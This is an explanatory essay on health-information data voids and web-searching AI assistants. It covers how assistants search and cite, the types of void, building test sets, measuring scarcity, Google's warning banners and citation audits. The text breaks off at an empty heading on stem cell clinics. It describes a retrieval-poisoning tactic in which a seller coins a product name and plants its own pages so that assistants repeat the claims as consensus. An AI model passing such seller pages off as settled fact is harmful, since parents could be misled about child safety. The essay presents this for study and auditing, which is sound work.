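# Data voids in health information and AI assistants that search the web

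## How an assistant searches the web, and what a data void is

A data void is a web search for which few or no reliable and relevant pages exist, so the results come from whoever has published on the subject. Researchers first described the problem in 2018, as a weakness of search engines. It may also affect web-searching assistants, which are chatbots and search summaries that retrieve web pages and write an answer from them. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, such as working out what is causing a symptom. They surveyed 3,488 people in June 2026 and asked about chatbots in general, not only those that search the web.

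Suppose a parent reads on a forum that a supplement called Ulvexa greatly helped somebody's child, and asks an assistant whether it is safe. The seller made up the name a month ago and wrote the only three pages that mention it: a shop, a page of frequently asked questions, and a blog at a different web address. Ulvexa is a fictional product, invented by Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* to introduce an experiment. They put their own pages online to see whether assistants would repeat them. Large language models (LLMs) are the systems that write an assistant's answers.

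For a question like the parent's, a source is reliable if it meets criteria set in advance: it has an accountable author, cites evidence, and does not sell the treatment under discussion. The seller's pages fail the last criterion even if everything on them is true. Ulvexa might be harmless, but nobody without a stake in the answer has checked.

### From the question to the answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model retrieved documents to answer from. OpenAI and Google have published outlines of how their products do this on the open web, but not full specifications.

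The assistant first decides whether to search. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a help page from 2026, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also turn search on manually. If the model answers from memory, the seller's pages can't affect the answer through search. But a month-old name is unlikely to be in the model's training data, and Guerra and colleagues observe that prompts about such new names are especially likely to trigger a search. The assistant therefore relies most on web pages for the questions where those pages are worst.

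Next the model writes search queries, which often look little like the user's sentence. OpenAI gives the example of a biotech researcher asking about new cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein. ChatGPT might begin with "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", review the results, and then try a narrower query, such as "CHS-114 conference 2025". Google's model can generate several related queries at once, which Google calls "query fan-out". For example, it turns a question about a weedy lawn into separate searches on herbicides, on removing weeds without chemicals and on prevention. This step gives the parent the best chance of getting past the seller's pages. A query built around "Ulvexa" can match only those pages, but a follow-up query using the active ingredient's ordinary name could reach a paediatric reference or a poisons centre. That depends on the seller having listed the ingredient,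 and if the ingredient has an invented name too, the follow-up query will run into the same data void.

The queries go to a search engine, which may belong to another company. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* names Microsoft's Bing as the engine that may receive queries from the business and university versions. Google's own AI features (AI Overviews, the summaries on its results page, and AI Mode, a separate search mode) use the ranking systems behind ordinary Google Search. These features leave out some bad pages, because Google shows only pages it has already indexed (stored in its searchable catalogue) and its spam filters block others. A month-old shop's pages may not be indexed yet. Once they are, ranking offers little protection, because it only puts the available pages in order. If the index holds just three pages on Ulvexa, the best of them comes first even if it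 is poor.

The assistant selects which pages in the ranked list to read. OpenAI says that ChatGPT weighs several factors meant to favour relevant and reliable information, but does not list them. A selection step that considered who publishes a page could discard the shop. It would then have to discard the other two pages as well, and the assistant would need a way to answer without any sources. A cruder step that only looked for variety would do harm, because it would wrongly treat the shop and the blog as independent sources based on their different web addresses.

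The system then reads the pages and may take a passage from one without its context. "Gentle enough for toddlers" is easier to recognize as a sales claim when it appears next to a checkout button. Search engines had this problem before assistants did. Robertson, Dunphy and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Search Directives on Social Media*, searched Google for "ivermectin" and "cancer", each in quotation marks. Ivermectin is an antiparasitic drug that became popular as an alternative treatment during the COVID-19 pandemic. Google's featured snippet, an extract shown at the top of the results, suggested that the drug could cure cancer, which nobody had yet tested in humans.

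The model then writes an answer, combining the passages with what it learned in training. A careful answer would point out that every page on Ulvexa comes from its seller. But the model might instead write "Ulvexa is generally considered safe for children", and "generally considered" would present one company's advertising as a consensus. An answer inherits a fault when the fault passes into it from the search results, as it would here.

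Finally, the assistant may link to its sources. Guerra and colleagues sort retrieved pages into four categories: a page is *used* if its content appears in the answer without a link, *cited* if both content and link appear, *listed* if only the link appears, and *absent* if neither does. A parent can open the link to a cited shop and recognise it as a shop, but can't do so when the shop's page is used without a link. OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open them. It isn't clear that many do. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people online, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Of those 63, 12 had cross-checked the information and 30 had followed the advice. Both shares were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. People seem to follow and verify chatbot advice less often than advice from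 these other sources, though 63 paid respondents are weak evidence for this.

### What makes a void

The term "data void" comes from Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Bing. Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, applied it to search terms for which the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". The number of hits is a bad guide to whether a term is a data void. Their example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of about 500 people. Bing and Google each reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page held mostly entries that weather and directory sites generate automatically for every town in the country. Anyone who wrote a few pages about the town, with a little search optimisation, could have reached the top of the results.

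Hardly anyone was searching for Harrold-Oklaunion, so the void did no damage. Nieman Lab (2020) defines a void by both high demand for information and a low supply of credible answers. In this sense, Ulvexa was harmless until the forum post.

The 2018 version of *Data Voids* listed three types of data void. In the 2019 revision, Golebiewski and boyd described five and took most of their examples from politics and extremism. All five types have counterparts in health.

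*Breaking news* can create a data void when many people search for a topic before reliable sources have had time to write about it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people looked up hydroxychloroquine, favipiravir, dexamethasone and other candidate treatments while researchers were still testing them. Some turned out to work and others less so. Nieman Lab warned that people could self-medicate, stockpile drugs and overdose where search results contained more speculation than fact. Legitimate reporting eventually fills this kind of void, so the danger is greatest early on.

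*Strategic new terms* are names, such as Ulvexa, that somebody coins, publishes pages about and then spreads. The seller does not have to outrank any hospital in search results, because no hospital is competing for the word. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), boyd recalled that when she and Golebiewski began looking into such techniques in 2016, the groups using them included "supplement salesmen", conspiracy theorists and hate groups.

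*Outdated terms* outlive the writing about them, since authors move to a new name sooner than searchers do. "Minimal brain dysfunction" is an old label for much of what clinicians now diagnose as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Someone who finds it in a decades-old school file and types it into a search box could miss most of what clinicians have written since. (That is an illustration of the mechanism, not a void that anyone has measured.)

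*Fragmented concepts* arise when two groups discuss the same subject in different words, and each vocabulary leads to a different set of pages. A speaker quoted by UNC Gillings (2023), the public health school of the University of North Carolina, explained how this happens with vaccines. The question "are vaccines safe?" leads to good pages because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) prepared material for it. A parent in a Facebook group opposed to vaccination has already learned from the group that the answer is no, so the parent will search for the group's terms instead and find the group's pages.

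*Problematic queries* include searches whose wording already assumes a disputed or false claim, which can be called loaded questions. Robertson and colleagues found a video that showed viewers the search "vaccines causing death". That phrase appears on pages by campaigners but seldom on doctors' pages about vaccine safety.

The last two kinds overlap, and Guerra and colleagues do not consider the list exhaustive. For someone building an assistant, it is probably more useful to divide data voids by whether a good page exists. When the wording is outdated, fragmented or problematic, a good page often exists under other words. Google says its systems can now recognise a relevant page without an exact match to the query, and a language model that rewrites the query may help further. For a newly coined product or a treatment in the news that nobody has assessed, better matching will not help because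 there is no good page to find.

### How people come to search for a particular term

Few parents would think to search for Ulvexa unless someone mentioned it to them. Golebiewski and boyd described manipulators who first create pages about a phrase and then prompt people to search for it, for example by mentioning it on talk radio or adding it to a Wikipedia entry. Guerra and colleagues add church groups, WhatsApp groups and Reddit threads to these channels. In their version of the example, a stranger on a parents' forum claims that nothing else helped and urges the others to look up Ulvexa.

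Robertson and colleagues gave the name "search directives" to text or media that could prompt someone to search online. A directive may be a link to a ready-made results page, a line of text, an image, or a video. Readers who follow one feel that they discovered the material on their own, which makes it more persuasive. The directive's author also avoids posting a direct link to the offending material, which a moderator might catch.

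They trained a classifier to find these prompts and ran it on some 225,000 posts containing the word "search" from Gab, a social network, dated April 2021 to March 2023. It labelled about a quarter of the posts as directives. The most frequent search term in the directives was "died suddenly", the slogan of a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 vaccines. Another recurring directive told readers to look up ivermectin and cancer, in some cases on the website of the US National Institutes of Health, to lend the claim the institutes' authority. The earliest such post that the team found dates from May 2021, almost two years before the earliest fact-check, in February 2023. The study counted posts and did not measure how many readers went on to search.

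Some directives to search are well meant. One Twitter account posted links to a search for "died suddenly" restricted to dates before the vaccines existed, to show that people had died suddenly then too. Scientific American's *How Search Engines Boost Misinformation* recounts that in 2021 the office of the US Surgeon General recommended that people unsure of a health claim type it into a search engine and see whether a credible source had verified it. This advice is sound for claims that credible sources have addressed, but following it for Ulvexa leads straight to the shop.

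The assistant receives an ordinary question from a worried parent, with the seller's terms already in it. It does not see the forum post.

### Failures that resemble a data void

An assistant can give a bad health answer for several reasons other than a data void, and the remedies differ. Three checks distinguish most cases: whether reliable pages on the question exist, whether the cited pages support the answer, and whether the assistant makes the same error with search turned off.

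| What went wrong | Reliable pages on the question | Cited pages support the answer | Error survives with search off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer inherited a data void | Few or none | Yes | No, though the model may invent something instead |
| The answer gave one side of a real dispute | Many, in disagreement | Some do | Possibly |
| The answer claimed certainty where science has none | Often some, with the uncertainty set out | Not the reliable ones | Possibly |
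| The model invented a fact | Either | No | Often |
| False material got into the training data | Either | Either | Yes |

Specialists disagree about who should have routine screening for prostate cancer, and they have published at length on both sides, so an assistant should report the disagreement fairly. A data void can make a settled question look similarly disputed. Doctors give newborns an injection of vitamin K to prevent bleeding, and there is no serious medical argument about it. Yet a Lifehacker writer who searched for "vitamin K shot" found that roughly half the results were medical pages and half were pages opposed to the injection, and remarked that a newcomer would think there was a legitimate debate. This is a borderline void, because the CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics both had clear pages on the subject, and the problem was partly how the results were ranked.

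Unanswered questions are harder to distinguish from data voids. In her 2024 essay, boyd took three types of ignorance from scholars of the subject (what nobody yet knows, what people have forgotten, and what somebody has deliberately polluted) and added a fourth, knowledge that exists but not in a public, machine-readable form. If no one has tested a drug in children and a medicines agency has published a page saying so, the question is unanswered but there is no data void, because the assistant can retrieve the page and report that nobody knows. For Ulvexa, there is neither a trial nor a page saying that none has been done. Ulvexa may also be an example of boyd's fourth type, if a laboratory has analysed the product and the report is in a filing cabinet.

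Many evaluations measure grounding, the degree to which the cited pages support the statements in an answer. A grounding check can detect invention, which computer scientists usually call hallucination, but not an inherited void. An invented dose fails the check because no page contains it, but an answer copied faithfully from the Ulvexa shop passes because the shop's page supports it.

Training data poisoning happens earlier, when someone gets false text into the material a developer uses to build the model. The error then stays in the model until the developer retrains or corrects it. Guerra and colleagues exclude this problem from their study. An inherited void arises while the assistant is answering, and it can disappear the same day if the page goes offline or a better one appears. It also doesn't require a large volume of false material. Guerra and colleagues cite an audit that attributed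 the presence of Kremlin-linked websites in chatbot answers to data voids rather than a flood of propaganda.

### Compared with a page of results

Assistants may make data voids more dangerous because of how they present what they find. Guerra and colleagues argue that on a traditional results page, readers can see the odd mix of blogs and fringe forums and the absence of reputable names. A parent who searched for Ulvexa on a traditional search engine would see a shop, its FAQ page, a blog with the same logo, and then perhaps nothing relevant. The assistant turns these results into two fluent paragraphs, in the same tone it would use for paracetamol.

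That argument assumes people read the warning signs, and the evidence on that is discouraging. In five experiments, described in an abstract reproduced by Nieman Lab, people who searched online to evaluate false news articles became more likely to believe them. The effect was concentrated among those whose search engines returned lower-quality information. The experiments tested news stories rather than supplements, but the parent's situation is similar. The results page is also a low standard for comparison, because the first page can be poor and people rarely look further. Golebiewski and boyd reported in 2018 that fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone past the first page. In July of that year, ECRI's *Top Results, Questionable Advice* (2018) cited a finding from the magazine Wired that the top Google result for "vitamin K shot" advised parents to skip it, while the CDC's recommendation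 came fourth.

Unlike a list of links, an assistant can also send a follow-up query about the ingredient, which a tired parent would not think to do, and can compare the three pages and notice that one company wrote them all. Google's *AI features*, an earlier version of the company's guidance, says that its AI answers display "a wider and more diverse set of helpful links" than a classic search. That is Google's description of its own product, and a wider search is of little use when there is nothing else to find. The model's training may help more. A model trained on no text that mentions Ulvexa has still been trained on a great deal of text about supplements, and can tell an American parent that supplements are sold without the approval that medicines need and that a pharmacist can review the ingredient list.

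An assistant can also say that it found nothing reliable. boyd recalled that when she and Golebiewski were writing, search engines never displayed the message "there is not enough information here"; their designers had built them to always return something. Between 2020 and 2022, Google added banners for weak or fast-changing results. An assistant could put the same warning in the first line of its reply to the parent.

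## Finding the health questions on which reliable pages are scarce

The data void around Ulvexa was easy to find because researchers invented Ulvexa. Real data voids occur for search phrases that a doctor or developer might never think to type, so a test set has to start from the words that patients, sellers and campaigners already use. Someone then has to search for each phrase, read the results and decide whether any of them gives a trustworthy answer.

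### Collecting real wordings

Autocomplete suggestions show how other people have finished the same phrase. Patient forums supply lay terms for symptoms and side effects, and the websites of clinics and shops supply brand names for treatments that a medical reference lists under another name or omits. Claims already in circulation are another source of queries, because parents will search for stories they half remember. In March 2026, PolitiFact collected myths about the vitamin K injection for newborns, including that it causes jaundice and that it is linked to leukaemia. The jaundice claim goes back to the 1950s, when doctors gave doses of up to 30 milligrams, against 1 milligram today, and noticed jaundice. The leukaemia claim goes back to a 1990 study that found an association with childhood cancer, which later studies failed to reproduce.

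Wordings taken from fact-checks are biased towards questions that a reliable source has already answered. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* that fact-checkers never cover most false narratives. A test set built only from fact-check archives would therefore miss the data voids with the fewest reliable pages.

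In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) collected search queries from social media instead of choosing topics themselves. They gathered 5.25 million posts that linked to one of 25 search engines and extracted the query from each link that led to a page of results. This gave them about 1.4 million different queries, posted between 2006 and 2023, on subjects ranging from cricket to "covid vaccine detox". The method finds phrases that researchers would not have guessed. However, it misses phrases that people share by word of mouth, in plain text or in pictures, and many of the queries it collects have nothing to do with health.

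Researchers can also work backwards from an unreliable website. Robertson and colleagues mention "dredge words", queries for which unreliable sites rank highly. For a supplement seller, researchers would start with the shop's address and find which searches put it near the top.

### Changing one thing at a time

In *Fake News or Weak Science?*, Arif, Al-Jefri and colleagues (2018) searched Google for two keywords, "vaccines" and "autism", instead of a question such as "do vaccines cause autism?". Results for a question would have depended on its phrasing, and they needed searches that matched across six languages. Someone looking for data voids wants to see how results differ between phrasings, so each question needs several versions, as in these made-up examples.

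| What changes | Vitamin K injection | Ulvexa |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | is the vitamin K shot safe for newborns | is Ulvexa safe for children |
| Loaded wording | why does the vitamin K shot cause leukaemia | why do doctors hide Ulvexa from parents |
| Technical term | is phytomenadione safe for newborns | the neutral question, with the ingredient's chemical name |
| Language and country | the neutral question in Italian, searched from Italy | the same |

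Adding a single loaded word to a search can be enough to bring up unreliable sites. Aslett and colleagues recorded the searches of people who were checking a false article about an "engineered famine" caused by COVID-19 lockdowns and vaccine mandates. None of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, while 63% of those that used "engineered famine" returned at least one. These searches concerned only one article, but the pattern is what one would expect from a loaded phrase.

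Lay terms cause a different problem, because they can lead patients to pages that may be reliable but cover the wrong condition. The NZ Herald gives the example of a swollen belly. A search for "bloating" brings up advice to eat more slowly and avoid milk, which is fine if the cause is air. If the cause is fluid, which can be a sign of liver disease or ovarian cancer, the right term is "ascites", and the patient will probably learn it only after a doctor's examination.

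The amount of detail in a question also matters. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, the audit of chatbots and Kremlin-linked websites mentioned earlier, tested 13 prompts on ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 on 22 April 2025. Three prompts were about broad claims that major media had already debunked, and the rest were mostly about narrow claims with names, figures or places that hardly anyone else had covered. Of 416 answers, 34 referred to the Kremlin-linked sites, almost all of them in response to narrow prompts. The audit did not cover health, and newer models have replaced these four, but it would be easy to pair broad and narrow health questions in the same way.

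A narrow question has to keep the seller's term. Guerra and colleagues evaluated only prompts containing the words a user would have picked up from the forum or the group chat. They left out general questions such as "What supplements are safe for my kids?", which would never lead to the seller's pages. They also varied the user's tone between neutral, sceptical and excited. Tone is separate from whether a question is loaded, since a parent can be excited about Ulvexa and still ask a fair question, or calmly ask why doctors are hiding it.

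The number of searches grows quickly. Twenty questions, each in a neutral and a loaded form, with a lay and a technical term, in two languages, make 20 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 160 searches. At ten results per search, someone has to read 1,600 results.

### Counting the pages that answer

A workable way to measure scarcity is to count the pages among the first ten search results that are reliable and answer the question, counting pages that share an owner or a text only once. A count of zero means there is a data void, but how many pages above zero are still too few is a matter of judgement. If there is only one, an assistant has no other good page among those results to check it against.

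Suppose a search for "is Ulvexa safe for children" returns the seller's three pages, the forum thread, a health agency's page on giving supplements to children, a hospital's page on vitamins for toddlers, and four pages about companies with similar names. A second search, for "can a six-month-old eat honey", returns seven pages from health services and hospitals that say no and explain the risk of infant botulism, two of them with identical text. It also returns a health service's weaning guide that doesn't mention honey, and two pages that do answer the question, one from a recipe blog and one from a honey producer. These invented results give the following counts.

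| Among the first ten results | Ulvexa | Honey |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 2 | 8 |
| Answer the question | 4 | 9 |
| Reliable and answer the question | 0 | 7 |
| The same, with copies merged | 0 | 6 |

Ulvexa scores 2 for reliability and 4 for relevance. Neither score looks alarming, but no page is both reliable and relevant, so the void shows up only in the combined count. The health agency's page is the most likely to mislead a tester. It is accurate, comes from a source that any checklist would accept, and includes advice to ask a doctor before giving a child a supplement. But it has no information about what is in Ulvexa or how the supplement affects a four-year-old. If an assistant cited it for the sentence "Ulvexa is safe for children", the agency would appear to support the seller's claim.

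Testers need to decide what counts as answering a question before they look at any search results. For a safety question, a page might have to name the product or its active ingredient, cover the right age group and include information about harm. A page reporting that nobody has tested the ingredient in children should count as an answer, since it gives the assistant accurate information to pass on.

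"Reliable" is harder to define. Arif and colleagues used the JAMA score, a medical journal's checklist for whether a page gives its author, date, references and owner. *Online Information of COVID-19* applied their method to Google results in March and April 2020. The Ulvexa shop could quickly meet all four criteria, so testers also need the rule against selling the treatment. The type of institution isn't a sufficient test either. *Reliability of information about the use of antiepileptic drugs during pregnancy* found that, on three Chinese search engines, being a hospital website was the factor most strongly associated with low reliability. Pages without advertisements did much better than pages with them.

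People disagree when they make these judgements. Ghezzi, Bannister and colleagues (2020), in *Online Information of Vaccines*, had two raters code each page as positive, negative or neutral about vaccines, which is simpler than deciding whether it reliably answers a question. The raters agreed on 85% of a sample of 59 English pages. Kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.67 in English and ranged from 0.61 in Spanish to 0.82 in Italian. Disagreement on 15% of pages is one or two results in every ten. This hardly matters for the honey question, which scores 6. For a question that scores 0 or 1, a single disputed page determines whether a void exists, so two people should rate every page and a third should settle the differences, as in Ghezzi and colleagues' study.

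Looking up each website in a list of quality ratings is faster than reading the pages, but it can miss a void when the list omits some of the sites. Robertson and colleagues had 1.4 million queries, too many to rate by hand, so they used a list that scores 11,519 web domains from 0 to 1 for quality. They averaged the scores on each results page and treated an average of 0.5 or less as a void. For Ulvexa, the seller's new addresses would not be on the list, but the health agency and the hospital might well be, at perhaps 0.95 and 0.90. The average over the rated sites would then be 0.925, and the void would look like one of the best-covered subjects on the web. Gaps in the ratings are common. In the first of the study's three rounds, more than a third of the results pages contained no rated site, excluding social media.

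Reliable domains can also carry unreliable pages. *Bad News* found an anti-vaccine article by a doctor among the top ten results of a Google search in Italian for the influenza vaccine. The article was in the online comment section of the newspaper *Il Fatto Quotidiano*. Domain scores are still useful for choosing which results pages to read first.

### The same search on other engines, in other languages, in other years

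Arif and colleagues searched their two keywords on eight national or international versions of Google between June and September 2017, and read up to 200 results from each. On Google.com, the first page with a negative stance on vaccines ranked 43rd. The British, Australian and French-language searches each had one such page in the top ten, the Italian, Portuguese and Mandarin searches had two each, and the Arabic search had three. No government website appeared in the top ten in French, Italian or Portuguese. An English-only test set run from an American address would have missed nearly all of this.

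Ghezzi and colleagues compared search engines by searching for "vaccines autism" from Britain, Italy, Spain and Belgium, using logged-out browsers with cleared histories, and coding the first 30 results. The table gives the number of vaccine-negative pages for six of the engines in the countries where the researchers tested them.

| Search engine | English (UK) | Italian | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
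| Google.com | 0 | – | – | – |
| Local Google | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Bing | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Yahoo | 7 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| DuckDuckGo | 5 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Mojeek | 16 | – | – | 12 |

The Spanish differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the Italian ones are statistically significant only against Google.com. The English and French gaps are harder to dismiss. They matter for assistants because the developer chooses the search engine, and the user may not know which one it is. Adding engines to a test brings less variety than expected. Ghezzi and colleagues found that Ecosia's and Swisscows' results overlapped with Bing's by up to 70%, and that Ecosia and Qwant often returned identical lists.

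Neither audit measured scarcity. "Vaccines and autism" is one of the best-covered questions in medicine, and in the 2017 searches between 43% and 70% of pages were in favour of vaccines. Ghezzi and colleagues chose the topic partly because the scientific consensus makes pages easy to grade. The audits show how far ranking can push bad pages up when plenty of good ones exist. Their figures are not strictly comparable, because the 2020 study counted pages that merely call for more research on the link as negative, on the grounds that readers take such a call as a sign of doubt.

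The vitamin K injection is closer to a data void, or at least it was in 2018, when a page telling parents to skip it outranked the CDC. Engineers had known about the underlying problem for years. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Matt Cutts, formerly of Google, called it the "evil unicorn problem" because there is so little content about evil unicorns. No search engine is safest for every question. The Lifehacker writer who searched for "vitamin K shot" found that Bing was better than Google at putting legitimate pages at the top, while Ghezzi and colleagues found the reverse for autism.

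This case has also changed over time. The American Academy of Pediatrics now has a page that addresses the misleading claims about newborn care. Joseph Mercola, a prominent vaccine sceptic who used to oppose the vitamin K injection, wrote that "vitamin K saves lives" two days after ProPublica contacted him for an article about babies who had died without it. A list of sources compiled in 2018 would now be wrong about him. The question is still pressing despite the additional reliable pages. Scientific American's *A Vitamin Shot Given at Birth Prevents Lethal Brain Bleeds* reports that, in the medical records of more than five million US births, the share of newborns who did not get the injection rose from 2.92% in 2017 to 5.18% in 2024. Nobody has shown how much search results had to do with the rise.

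### Google's banners as a void detector

Google used its own estimate of when results are poor to add warning banners to its results pages. One banner warned that there weren't many great matches for a search, another that the results were changing quickly, and a third that some results might not have reliable information on the topic. If the banner about reliability worked well, a tester could simply collect the queries that triggered it.

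Robertson and colleagues entered all 1.4 million queries into Google from a fixed location in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. About 1% produced a banner, and at least 97.9% of those banners were about poor matches. The low-quality banner appeared for 301 queries (0.021%) in the first round, 0.015% in the second and none in the third. Google had updated its ranking in August 2024, but average domain quality rose only from 0.782 to 0.792 over the year, and many queries that used to trigger the low-quality banner still returned poor sites. The researchers concluded that Google may have discontinued the banner.

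Even while the banner existed, it appeared inconsistently. Five months later, 154 of the 301 queries had lost it and 74 others had gained it. In June 2024 the team repeated the 301 searches 73 times, roughly every four hours. Forty queries always produced a banner, 166 never did, 90 sometimes did, and five returned no results. "Mrna prions", which reliably brought up anti-vaccine articles and posts, had a banner in 56 of the 73 rounds.

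The banner never appeared for queries with a search operator, such as the "site:" command that restricts results to one website. People shared a link to one such query, "Covid vaccine detox site:naturalnews.com", on social media. Every result comes from a site with a quality score of 0, and a reader who clicks on the link may not notice the restriction.

By the average-score definition, between 0.63% and 0.83% of results pages were voids, around 40 times as many as had banners. Robertson and colleagues also trained a model on the pages that Google had flagged, using the query and the results, and it found 58 times as many voids as banners in the first round and 29 times as many in the second. These multiples are uncertain. Fewer than a fifth of the pages that Google flagged were voids by the average-score definition, so the two methods mostly identified different pages. When the team tested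 whether the model could predict the 74 queries that later gained a banner, its 1,000 most confident predictions included only 15 of them, perhaps partly because Google's banners were so erratic. The finding that the banner covered very few poor results pages still holds, but the exact multiple is probably unreliable.

### What searching does to belief

Aslett and colleagues ran the five experiments mentioned earlier, in which searching made false news more believable. They gave American participants popular recent articles and asked some participants to search online before judging whether an article was true. They used the majority verdict of six professional fact-checkers as the standard.

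In the first experiment, participants judged articles within 48 hours of publication, and encouraging them to search raised the share who rated a false article as true by 5.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 19%. In the second, participants judged a false article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had first rated it false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had first rated it true changed their answer to false or misleading. The third repeated this with the same articles three to six months after publication, when fact-checkers had had time to assess them, and the effect was nearly the same, at 6.6 points. The fourth, which is the most relevant to health, used false articles about the effects of COVID-19 in June 2020, and searching raised belief in them by 6.7 points.

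In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and the top ten Google results. Searching raised belief in false articles by 10.7 points. Belief was higher than among people who had not searched when at least a tenth of a participant's results came from unreliable news sites, but not when every result came from a highly rated site. The team could not assign people to good or bad results at random, so those who got bad results may have differed in other ways. For example, people with weaker digital skills were more likely to paste in the article's own headline or address. About 9% of queries contained the headline or address, and 77% of those returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries.

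In the same experiment, searching also raised belief in true articles by 15 points. The evidence on false health claims is mixed. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched the web, and their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Whether searching helps seems to depend on what there is to find, which is a reason to measure scarcity for each question separately instead of asking whether people should search.

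### How often real searches end in a void

The figures so far don't measure how often an ordinary person encounters a data void, because researchers chose most of the queries on the basis that they might return poor results. Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier audits for this in *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*. Working partly at Microsoft, they drew two random samples from real Bing searches, totalling about 14 billion results pages. The first, from June to August 2022, gave popular queries more weight, and the second, from April to June 2023, consisted largely of rare ones. Unreliable news sites appeared on 1.4% of the pages in the first sample and 0.9% in the second, while reliable news sites appeared on 27% and 41%.

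Many of the people who reached unreliable sites were looking for them. Over 82% of clicks on such sites followed a search for the site's own name, which does not indicate a data void. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, 2021) similarly reported that, among real Google users in 2018 and 2020, unreliable news made up a larger share of what people chose than of what Google showed them.

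These results are reassuring about news but less informative about health voids, because Greene and colleagues included a query only if it had at least once led to one of some 8,000 news and information sites rated by the company NewsGuard. A search for Ulvexa that returned only a shop, a blog and a forum would not have qualified, however many parents typed it. Greene and colleagues also counted bad sites but did not check whether a good page answered the question.

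The banner study's estimates are similar, ranging from 0.44% to 1.16% of results pages depending on the method and the date. Robertson and colleagues used them to suggest that Google users might encounter 38.5 million voids a day. That figure assumes five billion daily searches that resemble queries from social media posts, and they say their sample isn't representative. Nobody has yet published a comparable rate for health questions put to an assistant.

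A developer with access to an assistant's logs could estimate how common data voids are among users' health questions by drawing questions at random and counting the reliable pages that answer each. If the rate is near 1%, a sample of 200 would contain about two voids, with a 13% chance of containing none. That is too few to test an assistant on, so the developer also needs a separate set of deliberately chosen questions. The developer should never report the failure rate on that set as the rate that users experience.

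## Checking which sources assistants cite on health questions

Once a developer has a set of test questions, the next step is a citation audit, which means putting the questions to the assistant and examining the pages it cites. The developer has to check separately whether the source is credible, whether the page supports the sentence that links to it, and whether the answer is right.

The seller's shop supports the claim that Ulvexa is safe for children, but it isn't a credible source. A health agency's general page on supplements is credible but doesn't support the claim. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an unsupported instruction from Google's AI Overviews. Asked whether a parent should call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, the AI Overview told the parent to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited contained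 that instruction.

### Running the audit

The results of an audit depend on the model, the date, whether search was on, and whether the assistant had access to earlier conversations, so an auditor has to keep all of these constant and record them. Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, opened a new ChatGPT account, asked 100 consumer health questions in separate chats, and collected every answer on 11 January 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. After each question they asked for sources with links. This request ensures that there are sources to count, but it could also trigger a search that the assistant would otherwise have skipped.

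An auditor who doesn't ask assistants for sources has to report how many answers came without links, because an assistant that rarely links to clinics may rarely link to anything. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, found no cited website in 82% of Grok 3's answers and 38% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

Each question needs several runs, because the assistant can write different search queries each time and the search engine's results change. A clinic's page that turns up in nine runs out of ten is a bigger problem than one that turns up once. Location may matter too. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) found no significant differences between five locations in whether AI Overviews appeared for searches about baby care and pregnancy or in what they contained, but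 they looked only at English-language results in the United States. The vaccine searches described earlier varied by language.

The auditor then extracts the links, separating those attached to a particular sentence from those that appear only in a list of sources. The auditor also saves a copy of every page on the same day, since a seller can rewrite or delete a page at any time. Some sites block automated access. Agnoli and colleagues could not read about 12% of the pages that AI Overviews cited, and they left Reddit and Quora threads out of their comparison. When a forum thread is among the few results, as with the question about Ulvexa, someone has to open such pages by hand.

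Researchers can calculate the share of commercial links across all links or as an average per question. If an assistant gives 20 links for one question, ten of them commercial, and five links for another, none of them commercial, then 40% of all its links are commercial, but the average per question is 25%. A question with many links can dominate the overall share. The per-question average gives every question equal weight and is closer to what someone asking one question would see.

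The choice of owner categories can largely decide the result. Hu and colleagues rated hospitals and clinics as highly credible and healthcare service providers as medium, so a coder could defend putting a private clinic that sells stem cell injections in either group. Jacques and colleagues separated commercial health sites from professional practices' websites partly by a score for the web domain's prominence, which is unrelated to what the site sells. Neither scheme has a category for owners who sell the treatment in question, which is what someone looking for data voids most needs to know.

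Checkers can't judge a source by visible signs of editorial care alone. Jacques and colleagues found a statement of medical review on 71% of the cited pages from commercial health platforms but on only 13% of those from government bodies. A checklist that gave a point for such a statement would tend to favour the commercial sites.

### Stem cell clinics among the cited sources

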